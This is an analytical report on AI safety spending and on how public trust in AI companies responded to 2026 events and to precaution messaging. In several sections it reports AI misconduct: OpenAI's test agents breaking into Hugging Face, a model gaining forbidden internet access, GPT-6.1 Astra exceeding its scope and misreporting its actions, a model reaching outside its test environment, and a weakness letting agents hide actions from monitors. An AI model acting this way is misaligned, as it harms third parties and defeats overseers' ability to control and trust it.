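An older survey came closer to asking about neglect. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) found that 68% of 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019 wanted the field to give safety a higher priority. The share was 47% in a similar 2016 survey, which defined safety differently. Safety research was much smaller in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released, but researchers' opinions looked much the same afterwards. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues), a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, found that about 70% wanted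 safety research to have a higher priority. Both surveys asked about the field as a whole, so they don't show what researchers thought of the companies' own efforts.

### Can a small share be enough?

A small share of AI research devoted to safety may be enough if most AI research is harmless. A paper that uses an existing method to sort galaxies in telescope photographs doesn't need a matching safety paper. A fairer comparison would be between safety research on the most capable models and other research on those models, but ETO's count doesn't separate out research on those models.

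Safety work may also take fewer resources than the work it protects against. Training a frontier model takes vast amounts of computing power, while a small team can sometimes find a dangerous flaw by testing the finished model. Other developers can then use the team's method with little more effort than it takes to read about it. ETO found that safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, so other researchers do seem to notice this work. However, citations don't measure whether a method works.

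The field also couldn't put $36 billion to use quickly. That would be about $33 million per person per year for 1,100 people, or about $7 million if the true number were 5,000. Some of the money could go to computing time, but a company that had to spend 5% at once would be tempted to relabel existing work.

For these reasons, a low share is weak evidence of neglect, but safety work could still be inadequate. Critics of the industry can reply that what matters is whether the risks are under control. A company that spent 20% of its budget on safety and still couldn't contain its models would be doing too little, or doing the wrong things, while 1% would be enough for a company that could reliably contain its models.

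Evidence about past harms is mixed. Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database, which records cases where AI caused harm or nearly did, listed 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. More people were using AI, and the database relies heavily on press coverage, so the rise doesn't prove that systems became more dangerous. In the survey of business leaders, the share of organisations that had experienced an AI incident stayed at 8%. But among those that had, the share reporting three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, and the share rating their response excellent fell from 28% to 18%.

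On the AILuminate safety test, several frontier models earned good ratings in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when people deliberately tried to get around its safeguards. Stanford HAI concludes that responsible AI is "not keeping pace with the speed of AI deployment". That conclusion supports the public's suspicion, though "responsible AI" here covers topics from privacy to energy use, and Stanford HAI acknowledges large gaps in the data.

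The risks can grow while safety's share stays the same. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Its reviewers flagged the industry's move into military work as an emerging risk. A model that helps an army choose targets may need safety research beyond what was adequate for a chatbot.

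No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind safety researchers fear most, so outsiders have to rely on expert judgement about whether a company's plans for such extreme risks would work. The institute's panel gave no company better than a D+ for these plans, and a larger safety budget would improve the grade only if it produced a credible plan.

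## What did publicised events do to trust in AI companies?

Most people hear about safety and ethics work at AI companies only when something dramatic happens, such as a researcher resigning in protest, a company disbanding a team, or an AI system getting out of its test environment. In 2026 companies also made news by holding back, for example by refusing a military demand or cancelling a model. If people judge developers by such news, trust should fall after failures and rise after visible restraint. To check this, a pollster would have to ask similar people the same question just before and after an event, in weeks when little else happened. None of the events below had such a poll, so the evidence consists of single polls, app downloads and press coverage.

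### Earlier departures from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

In December 2020, Timnit Gebru left Google, where she co-led the Ethical AI team, after a dispute over a research paper on the risks of large language models. Managers wanted her to withdraw the paper or take Google employees' names off it. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. She described the dispute on Twitter, and more than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

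Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023, during much wider job cuts. The technology newsletter Platformer made the layoffs public. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, though someone who read only a headline might have thought it had given up ethics work altogether.

OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. In May 2024 one of the team's leaders, Jan Leike, resigned and wrote on social media that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then moved the remaining members to other groups.

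Polls show no clear effect of any of these events. Pew's figures on public concern about AI begin in 2021, after Gebru had left. Microsoft's cut came between the two Pew surveys that show the large jump in concern, but so did the release of GPT-4, which was much bigger news. In the summers before and after Leike's resignation, Pew found almost the same level of concern (52% and 51%). Pew asked about AI in general, so its results could easily miss a loss of trust in OpenAI. The events may also have mattered a good deal to AI researchers while few other people heard about them.

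### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains the company's own rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic removed that pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a pause by one company achieves little if less careful rivals carry on. The argument against it is that a pledge to pause matters most when keeping it would hurt the company.

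The new policy was available online, but Anthropic's dispute with the US military drew much more attention. Digiday's *How Anthropic's Pentagon refusal is paying off in downloads* points out that the company loosened its commitments in the same week that its popularity surged, and suggests that people were responding to the dispute rather than to the details of the policy.

That is plausible, though no pollster seems to have asked about the pledge. The surge doesn't show that people approved of the change or forgave it, because most had probably never heard of it. Trust in Anthropic may therefore have risen while the company gave up a commitment that is relevant to whether it deserves trust.

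### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

The more publicised event began when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's Claude models by Friday 27 February. Anthropic, which had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, would not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. A day before the deadline, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards*).

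Anthropic lost the contract, and the Pentagon later designated the company a supply chain risk. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), the Pentagon had agreed to limits similar to those Anthropic wanted.

People could respond at once by switching apps, and many did. Digiday collected measurements from several analytics companies:

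| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's rank among free iPhone apps in the US | 131st (30 January) | 1st (weekend of 28 February) |
| Claude downloads in a day | about 110,000 (28 February) | 185,510 (1 March) |
| ChatGPT downloads in a day | about 301,000 (28 February) | 312,210 (1 March) |
| Positive sentiment about Anthropic, out of 100 | 61.2 (before OpenAI's deal) | 63.9 (after it) |
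| Positive sentiment about OpenAI, out of 100 | 55.5 (before its deal) | 49.3 (after it) |

The 28 February download figures are calculated from the percentage increases that Digiday reports. They are a poor baseline because the dispute had already reached a crisis the day before. Claude had also spent most of February in the top 20, so it had already made much of its climb up the rankings.

The sentiment scores come from the analytics company Pulsar, which tracked how people talked about the two brands. After Anthropic refused the contract and OpenAI took it, Anthropic's lead grew from 5.7 points to 14.6, and about 70% of that growth came from a drop in OpenAI's score.

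ChatGPT also lost users. Sensor Tower (2026), which estimates app use, found that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in one day, on 28 February. Over the first four days, they averaged about three times their level in the previous month. Without the underlying numbers, it is hard to tell how many people uninstalled the app or what share they were of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million users.

Estimates differ on whether Claude overtook ChatGPT. Sensor Tower found that Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time, according to the Associated Press article *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Similarweb's figures, shown in the table, put ChatGPT well ahead. The two firms may have counted different days or countries.

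Anthropic said that more than a million people signed up for Claude each day of the following week, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Digiday's figures are less informative about the dispute because they cover longer periods. Among businesses with an AI supplier, for example, the share using Anthropic rose from 29% to 56% over a whole year.

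A download doesn't show why someone chose the app. President Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", and some people who urged others to leave ChatGPT cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a pro-Trump fund, Axios reported. Some new users were probably protesting against Trump, and others were probably curious about an app in the news.

### Sympathy, reputation and name recognition

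Polls taken around the dispute found more sympathy for Anthropic than for the Pentagon. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a survey of 1,976 adults by the polling company Morning Consult on 25 February, two days before the deadline. In it, 47% saw penalising Anthropic as government overreach, while 29% saw it as necessary for national security. But 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute, and only 12% had heard a lot.

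Many respondents already agreed with Anthropic's position. In the same survey, 79% said that a human should always make the final decision before lethal force, and 75% said AI wasn't yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. But when asked whom they trusted most with decisions about AI, only 14% chose AI companies, the same share as chose the military.

Two weeks later, opinion was sharply divided by party. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports a survey of 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March. After reading a description of the dispute, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth. Democrats backed Anthropic by 78% to 4%, and Republicans backed Hegseth by 62% to 14%. In the earlier survey, Republicans who knew of the dispute had been more evenly split, with 44% calling the penalty necessary and 39% calling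 it overreach. Opinion may have hardened along party lines, or naming Hegseth may have reminded Republicans which side their party was on.

Anthropic's popularity didn't extend to AI in general. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken between 27 February and 3 March, found that 26% viewed AI positively and 46% negatively, according to Fortune.

The dispute did not make Anthropic a household name either. Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026), in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, showed a list of companies to 2,187 registered voters from 13 to 20 March. Only 47% had heard of Anthropic, compared with 74% for OpenAI and at least 92% for each of the five largest technology companies. Very few people were bluffing, since only 1.8% claimed to know a made-up company. Democrats, who were the most inclined to take Anthropic's side, were also 20 percentage points more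 likely than Republicans to have heard of it.

By May, two polls had produced conflicting results on Anthropic's reputation. Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of well-known companies by reputation. But in the co/efficient poll that Veleonis published, more respondents viewed each company unfavourably than favourably. In the Harris Poll, people rate companies they say they know, which may favour a company known mainly to people who like it.

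The ranking can't show whether the dispute helped Anthropic, because it did not include the company before 2026, as The Washington Times (2026) noted. Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of Anthropic differed by only one point, which is surprising after the split in March. For OpenAI, the gap had grown from one point in 2024 to 12, with Republicans more positive.

The refusal of the Pentagon's terms is still the best evidence that a developer can gain users and sympathy through visible restraint. It is much weaker evidence about trust, and the download data cover only a few days.

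The government treated Anthropic's restraint as a reason not to rely on it. On 25 September, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could keep labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, ETV Bharat reported in *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that the company's intentions were noble but found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the military considered necessary. A California judge had ruled against the Pentagon in a separate case that summer.

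### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) when they broke into Hugging Face's computers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research published reports about the break-in. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part.

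The public could see a serious failure and, later, an unusually detailed outside investigation of it. Someone who followed the story closely might have lost confidence in OpenAI's ability to contain its systems but gained some in its willingness to let outsiders investigate.

No poll separates these reactions. The closest is a survey by CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab, published at the end of August. More than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI, and about 70% distrusted OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). If the break-in had driven these answers, more respondents should have distrusted Altman than Amodei, whose company had no part in it.

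Many of the young people in the survey who said they distrusted Amodei were probably expressing a view of AI bosses in general. Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) reports that more than two-thirds also distrusted the heads of Alphabet, Nvidia, Palantir and SpaceX. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) reports that in October, 83% of adults said they weren't familiar with Amodei, while 6% viewed him favourably and 12% unfavourably. Younger adults may know him better than older ones do.

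In a social media post quoted by Common Dreams, Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry that went back decades. That explanation places less blame on AI companies, but it is consistent with a survey in which every executive did badly.

### A resignation at Anthropic

In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly quit Anthropic because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity. The Straits Times reported that Evan Hubinger, a scientist who still worked there, echoed the warning and put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%. NDTV reported that Coxon had left before his equity vested. Giving up this financial stake probably made his warning more credible, since nobody could say that he profited from it.

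The public learned what two insiders feared, but very little about Anthropic's safety work. A reader might conclude that the company was careless, or that it was careful and the technology was dangerous anyway. Some might even think better of Anthropic because Hubinger was willing to voice such fears while employed there.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll on AI companies' efforts to prevent harm ended on 20 September, soon after Coxon left. There is no earlier result to compare it with, so it cannot show whether his resignation added to people's worry.

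### OpenAI's training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused some of its training twice after the break-in. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks. In September, one of its research models gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, after tightening security and cutting off internet access. The public learned this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

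Between the second pause and the restart, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users honestly what it had done.

Commentators found this decision both responsible and worrying, sometimes in the same article. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI with taking its duty to limit harm seriously. He also found the news very worrying, and argued that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public, even if it decides well.

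News headlines stressed the danger. *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (The Blaze, 2026) compared the model to a supervillain. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) at least mentioned both the cancellation and the reason for it.

However, many of the alarming figures in The Blaze's article came from UK government tests of GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model that OpenAI had already released. In simulations, Astra developed and tested an attack 38.8% of the time, more than four times as often as its predecessor. Readers could easily think these results came from the cancelled model and conclude that OpenAI had kept the dangerous system off the market.

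No published poll seems to have measured whether people took the cancellation as proof of care or of danger. Navigator Research surveyed Americans from 1 to 5 October, just after the news, and found that views of AI had recovered, as described earlier. The restraint may have reassured people, or the dip in September may have been temporary. In addition, 65% of respondents were unfamiliar with Altman, so OpenAI's decisions probably reached a limited audience.

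### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

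People who already trusted the companies could see the signing as six rivals accepting common rules, while people who didn't could see it as an attempt to avoid real ones. Earlier that month, most respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. But in May, 83% of voters in the co/efficient poll did not trust Congress to regulate AI responsibly, so a law might not have reassured them either.

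Navigator's October survey found that 52% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 33% approved. The report includes no earlier figure and no question about the accord, so it can't show whether the signing helped. When asked which party they trusted on AI, 44% said neither or were unsure, compared with 20% on immigration. Many Americans apparently had no settled political view of AI for the accord to confirm or change.

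### Firings and outside inspections in October

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI restarted its training the same day, and the public didn't know about either event at the time.

The three researchers published a letter about a week later. They accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) includes OpenAI's full statement.

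*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* account that appeared in Hindustan Times, shows how little outsiders could check about the dispute. OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking its models' internal designs to an outside safety expert, and found that some had used disappearing messages. The researchers said they had never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had also warned colleagues about new designs that would make AI systems harder to understand. Both sides could be partly right, since someone can break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety.

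In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) had the impression that most outsiders who discussed the firings believed the researchers, and he attributed this to OpenAI's track record. The people he reads are mostly AI specialists and enthusiasts, so his impression is weak evidence about the general public. It does suggest that earlier disputes can shape trust among people who remember them. Leike's resignation had no visible effect on national polls in 2024, but two years later it was part of the record specialists used to judge OpenAI.

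Anthropic also agreed that month to give METR's staff much the same access to its offices and internal systems as its own employees have, but not access to its model designs. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research examine its safety systems in a pilot. On 22 October, the two groups reported several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. METR also said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

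Inspections like these are meant to let outsiders judge whether a company deserves trust, but they can also produce worrying headlines. A company that allows no inspections avoids having its weaknesses reported this way.

### Failures compared with restraint

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms drew a clear public response, while OpenAI's cancellation of a model seems to have drawn a mixed one, even though both companies gave something up. One likely reason is that the refusal revealed no fault in Claude. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, it was evidence of integrity and did little to lower Anthropic's perceived ability. OpenAI's decision was also evidence of integrity, but to explain it, the company had to admit that it had built a model prone to deceiving people.

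The refusal was also easier to understand because it had a deadline, cost $200 million and involved an opponent whom about half the country already disliked. People who approved could respond immediately by installing an app. Customers had no similar way to reward OpenAI for a model they would never use, and they could not see any effect from its training pauses.

Some of the goodwill towards Anthropic came from anger at OpenAI. Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) includes a photograph of a display at the Capitol on 6 March protesting against OpenAI's Pentagon decision. Yet OpenAI had reportedly agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's. The bigger difference was that Anthropic had publicly stood up to the government.

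How much people react to an event may depend more on how visible it is than on how much it matters for safety. The change to Anthropic's pause pledge, which concerned the most extreme risks, passed almost unnoticed, while the dispute over military use made Claude the most downloaded free app in the country.

### Why before-and-after comparisons are weak here

The events of late summer came so close together that a poll could rarely follow one of them without following several:

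| Date in 2026 | What became public | Polls around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Break-in at Hugging Face | Annenberg, until 19 July |
| 18 August | OpenAI's first training pause | Reuters/Ipsos, in August |
| 26 August | Reports on the break-in | |
| Early September | Coxon's resignation from Anthropic | |
| 12 September | Calls by heads of AI companies to slow down | Reuters/Ipsos, until 20 September |
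| 25–28 September | OpenAI's second pause and the end of GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 29 September | White House accord | Reuters/Ipsos, 30 September – 5 October; Navigator Research, 1–5 October |
| 9 October | OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers | |
| 22–23 October | Weaknesses found at OpenAI, and its return to training | |

Between Navigator's September and October surveys, for example, OpenAI paused its training and cancelled a model, and the president hosted a summit with the companies. If the pause frightened people and the summit reassured them, the two effects could cancel out and leave the average unchanged.

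Few pollsters repeated a question about the companies. Reuters and Ipsos did repeat one about AI's effect on society, and the share of negative answers rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. Each poll had about 1,277 respondents, so the margin of error for the change is 1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64/1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61/1,277), or about 3.8 points, which is larger than the rise. Each poll would have needed roughly 2,000 respondents for a three-point rise to equal the margin of error.

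Opinion was also changing before the events began. *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026) collects dozens of results up to May. In one series from Wisconsin, the share of voters who thought the costs of large data centres outweighed their benefits rose from 55% to 70% in four months. Alberto claims that every available measure shows the same trend, which overlooks Gallup's finding that opinion improved between 2023 and 2025. But if views of AI were already getting worse in the spring, we would expect some further decline after July even without the break-ins by OpenAI's agents.

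A daily survey would have to be large to detect the effect of a single week. Jones's survey of support for AI reaches 11 people a day, or 77 a week. If half of them hold an opinion, the weekly margin of error is about 11 percentage points.

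## Does showing safety work raise trust?

Experiments can show how safety information affects trust more clearly than polls taken amid a stream of other news.

Someone who learns that a developer tests its models carefully may trust the developer more and worry less, but may also conclude that there is something to fear. Suppose a company announces that outside experts spent weeks checking whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Some readers will be glad that it checked, and others will learn for the first time that a chatbot might help with this. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, set out the same two predictions for mobile phones.

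Both predictions can be true of the same person, because someone can fear a technology and still trust the people who manage it. A passenger who watches airport staff search every bag may think more about bombs and also trust the airport more. Researchers therefore need to measure fear and trust separately.

### Grading imaginary companies

*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) reports a vignette experiment on what makes people trust a company that produces AI. In February 2024, 600 people in Singapore graded short descriptions of companies. The descriptions covered five traits with three possible levels each, giving 243 possible companies. Each participant graded 40 of them. The first 13 were practice, which left 16,200 grades to analyse.

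The table shows how much the middle and highest levels of each trait added to a company's grade, compared with the lowest level:

| Trait | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining how its AI works | No explanations | Selective explanations: +0.87 | Full explanations: +1.82 |
| Benevolence | Doesn't envision benefits for society or use customer feedback | Envisions benefits but ignores feedback: +0.69 | Envisions benefits and uses feedback: +1.52 |
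| Standards | Its own | National: +0.47 | International: +0.62 |
| Training data | A little, from public sources | A lot, from public sources: +0.43 | A little, designed for the task: +0.02 |
| Reliability | Works in standard environments | Also works in some complex ones: +0.12 | Also works in many complex ones: +0.14 |

The paper doesn't state the scale of the grades, so these numbers are mainly useful for comparing the traits. In a second task, participants chose which of two companies they trusted more. Each company had one trait at its highest level and the rest at the middle level. Companies that fully explained their technology won 72% of these comparisons, and companies with the highest reliability won 38%.

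Prissé and colleagues grouped the traits under ability, benevolence and integrity, the three perceptions in Mayer and colleagues' model of trust. But participants gave each company a single grade, so the experiment can't show which perception a trait changed. For example, the researchers counted transparency as a form of ability, but a participant could easily see it as honesty, which is closer to integrity.

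The researchers varied the traits independently, so the differences in grades must come from the descriptions. However, none of the descriptions mentioned safety testing, and a company can fully explain how its AI works without showing that it is safe. Prissé and colleagues also left out certification and government regulation because experts thought these had little practical meaning yet, and ethical behaviour because they considered it a precondition for anything a company does.

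The setting was also artificial. Participants came from Telegram groups for people who take part in experiments, and they saw bare descriptions with no company names. Few people would compare the standards and training data of two real companies side by side, and people's existing opinions of OpenAI or Meta might matter more than any of the five traits.

### What people say would reassure them

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, asked directly about assurances. Their survey covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. According to Gillespie and colleagues, members of online panels answered it between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. On average, 83% agreed that they would be more willing to trust an AI system if particular assurances were in place:

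| Assurance | Would be more willing to trust |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Someone monitors accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| Organisations train staff in safe use | 84% |
| Humans can correct or override the system | 84% |
| Laws or policies govern responsible use | 84% |
| The system meets international standards | 83% |
| It is clear who is accountable for mistakes | 82% |
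| An independent third party vouches for the system | 74% |

These answers are predictions, and people may be wrong about how they would react. Agreeing also had no consequences for respondents, and hardly anyone would claim that monitoring a system's accuracy makes them trust it less. The first seven assurances differ by only four points, which suggests that many people approved of anything that sounded careful.

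An assurance also can't reassure people who haven't heard of it. In the same survey, 83% of respondents weren't aware of any law, regulation or policy that applied to AI in their country. Many of the countries surveyed were in the European Union, whose AI Act had entered into force a few months earlier.

Gillespie and colleagues also built a statistical model of what predicts trust in AI systems. It gives each influence a coefficient, and a larger one means a stronger relationship:

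- Belief in current safeguards, combined with confidence in institutions: 0.62
- Expected benefits of AI: 0.23
- Knowledge of AI and training in it: 0.11
- Perceived risks: −0.08

The first coefficient covers both the belief that current laws and rules make AI safe and confidence that governments, companies, universities and hospitals will develop and use AI in the public's interest. It therefore doesn't isolate the effect of safeguards. A strong relationship is to be expected because such confidence is already close to trust.

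The model doesn't establish cause either. The researchers assumed that belief in safeguards leads to trust, but people who already trust AI may take it for granted that the rules are adequate. General faith in institutions could also lead people both to trust AI and to believe in the safeguards. Similarly, the coefficient of −0.08 for risk doesn't show that frightening people would lower their trust only slightly, because the survey didn't frighten anyone and measure the result.

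The accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped fund the study and would benefit from more demand for assurance, although the university team says it worked independently. Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* has similar limits. In March 2026, Just Capital had 2,012 US adults rank their priorities for AI. The top priorities were preventing harm, deception and manipulation, keeping humans in charge, and protecting personal data. Just Capital inferred that the public would be more likely to trust companies that show how they manage these risks. That is plausible, but the survey didn't test whether such disclosures raise trust.

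### When precautions raise concern

Some of the best experimental evidence for the opposite prediction comes from research on radiation from mobile phones and masts. Health authorities have found no convincing evidence that this radiation is harmful below the legal limits, but many still recommend precautions because some uncertainty remains.

In October 2003, Wiedemann and Schütz gave 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck a short text about "electrosmog". Everyone read that an international commission considered current exposure limits adequate. Three groups also read about one precaution each: keeping exposure as low as possible, keeping masts away from schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's decision to make its limits ten times stricter in some areas. On average, all three groups felt more threatened than those who read about no precautions, though the difference was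 only marginally significant for the advice to keep exposure low.

The first experiment didn't measure trust, but a second one with 84 people did. Some of them read that many local authorities wanted residents to help decide where masts should go. Those who read this trusted public health protection less than the others did, and didn't feel significantly more threatened.

This is weak evidence that taking precautions lowers trust. Each of the four groups had only about 21 people. The text also described local authorities disagreeing with the commission, which considered the limits adequate. Readers may have lost trust because officials seemed to disagree, rather than because residents would have a say.

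In *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty*, Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues (2006) followed this up with 639 people at two Swiss universities. Precautions again seemed to raise concern but not trust.

Böhmert (2018), in *The Public's Reactions to Precaution*, combined the results of earlier experiments and found that information about precautions raised the perceived risk of phones by 0.14 standard deviations and of masts by 0.18. These effects are small. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.14 means that a random person who read about precautions would see more risk than a random person who didn't about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the information had no effect. In Böhmert's own experiments, information about precautions didn't make people more anxious, or more likely to report symptoms near a fake Wi-Fi antenna.

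An average can also hide opposite reactions. Böhmert cites a British survey about a government leaflet on mobile phones. For each precaution in the leaflet, 40% to 50% of people said it made them more concerned, while 20% to 30% said it made them less concerned.

Later experiments have often found no general rise in concern. *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field* (Böhmert, Wiedemann and Croft, 2016) found none among Australians who read about precautions, but explaining why the precautions worked made people see more risk.

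The most recent experiment is also much larger than the Austrian ones. Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026), in *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, randomly assigned 2,169 people in Germany and Greece to one of three texts. The first gave basic facts about phone radiation, the second added advice on reducing your own exposure, and the third also explained the idea of precaution. People then answered on scales from 1 to 7:

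| Average answer | Basic facts | With advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about the radiation | 3.31 | 3.44 | 3.61 |
| Danger of phones if you take no precautions | 3.90 | 4.26 | 4.34 |
| Confidence that you can reduce your exposure | 4.54 | 5.08 | 5.09 |
| Trust in radiation authorities | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.37 |

The texts barely changed trust. The advice alone didn't significantly raise worry, but the longest text did, perhaps because readers took its length as a sign that the subject was serious or thought about it for longer. All of these effects were small compared with the difference between the two countries. Greek participants averaged 4.30 on worry and German participants 2.55, so differences that existed before the experiment mattered far more than the texts.

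Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues suggest that the older studies found more concern because they often described precautions taken by institutions, such as stricter limits. Readers can't act on those precautions themselves, whereas advice to use a headset gives them some control. This explanation remains untested because nobody in the 2026 experiment read about institutional precautions.

### From phone masts to AI models

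If that explanation is right, reactions to news of AI safety work are more likely to resemble those in the older studies. People who worry about phone radiation can make shorter calls, but reading about a frontier developer's tests doesn't give people a similar way to protect themselves if they worry that the company will lose control of a model.

AI safety reports contain results as well as precautions, and the same result can reassure some readers and frighten others. In Anthropic's tests, for example, Mythos 5.2 reached outside its test environment much less often than the previous version. A specialist may see a large improvement, but someone who had never heard of the problem learns that the model still sometimes reaches outside its test environment.

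On the other hand, most Americans already doubted in September 2026 that AI companies were doing enough to prevent serious harm, so hearing about a safety test may frighten them less than a text about phone masts frightened its readers. A specific risk they hadn't considered, such as biological weapons, may still frighten them.

The phone studies also attributed their information to scientific bodies or public authorities, which don't sell phones. An AI developer reports on its own product, so readers have more reason to question its motives. Böhmert leaves open whether his results apply to other risks. His results make it plausible that publishing safety work will raise some people's concern, but we can't use them to estimate by how much.

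A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign people to read an accurate summary of a developer's safety tests, an equally long text about its products, or nothing. They would then ask separately about fear of AI, trust in the system and trust in the developer. The product text would help separate the effect of the safety information from that of reading more about the company.

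### Motives and the charge of marketing

How people react to safety information probably depends on why they think the company published it. If they think the company wants to protect them, the information is evidence of benevolence. If they think it wants publicity, they may believe the danger it describes but not that it cares about them, which would make them more afraid without making them trust the company more. In Verasight's survey, far more people thought AI companies' proposals for regulation mainly served the companies than thought the proposals protected the public.

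Prissé and colleagues found some evidence in Singapore that people believe a company's message more when its actions support it. Full explanations raised a company's grade by an extra 0.40 if the company also envisioned benefits for society and used customer feedback. However, simply telling people about a good motive may not help. Böhmert reports that telling people authorities gave advice on phones to help worried people reduce their exposure had no effect on perceived risk.

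Critics have long suspected AI developers of using safety for publicity. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. Some researchers accused it of hype. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that warnings about all-powerful AI are another form of hype. They say these warnings make AI products look more capable than they are and distract from the harm the products already do.

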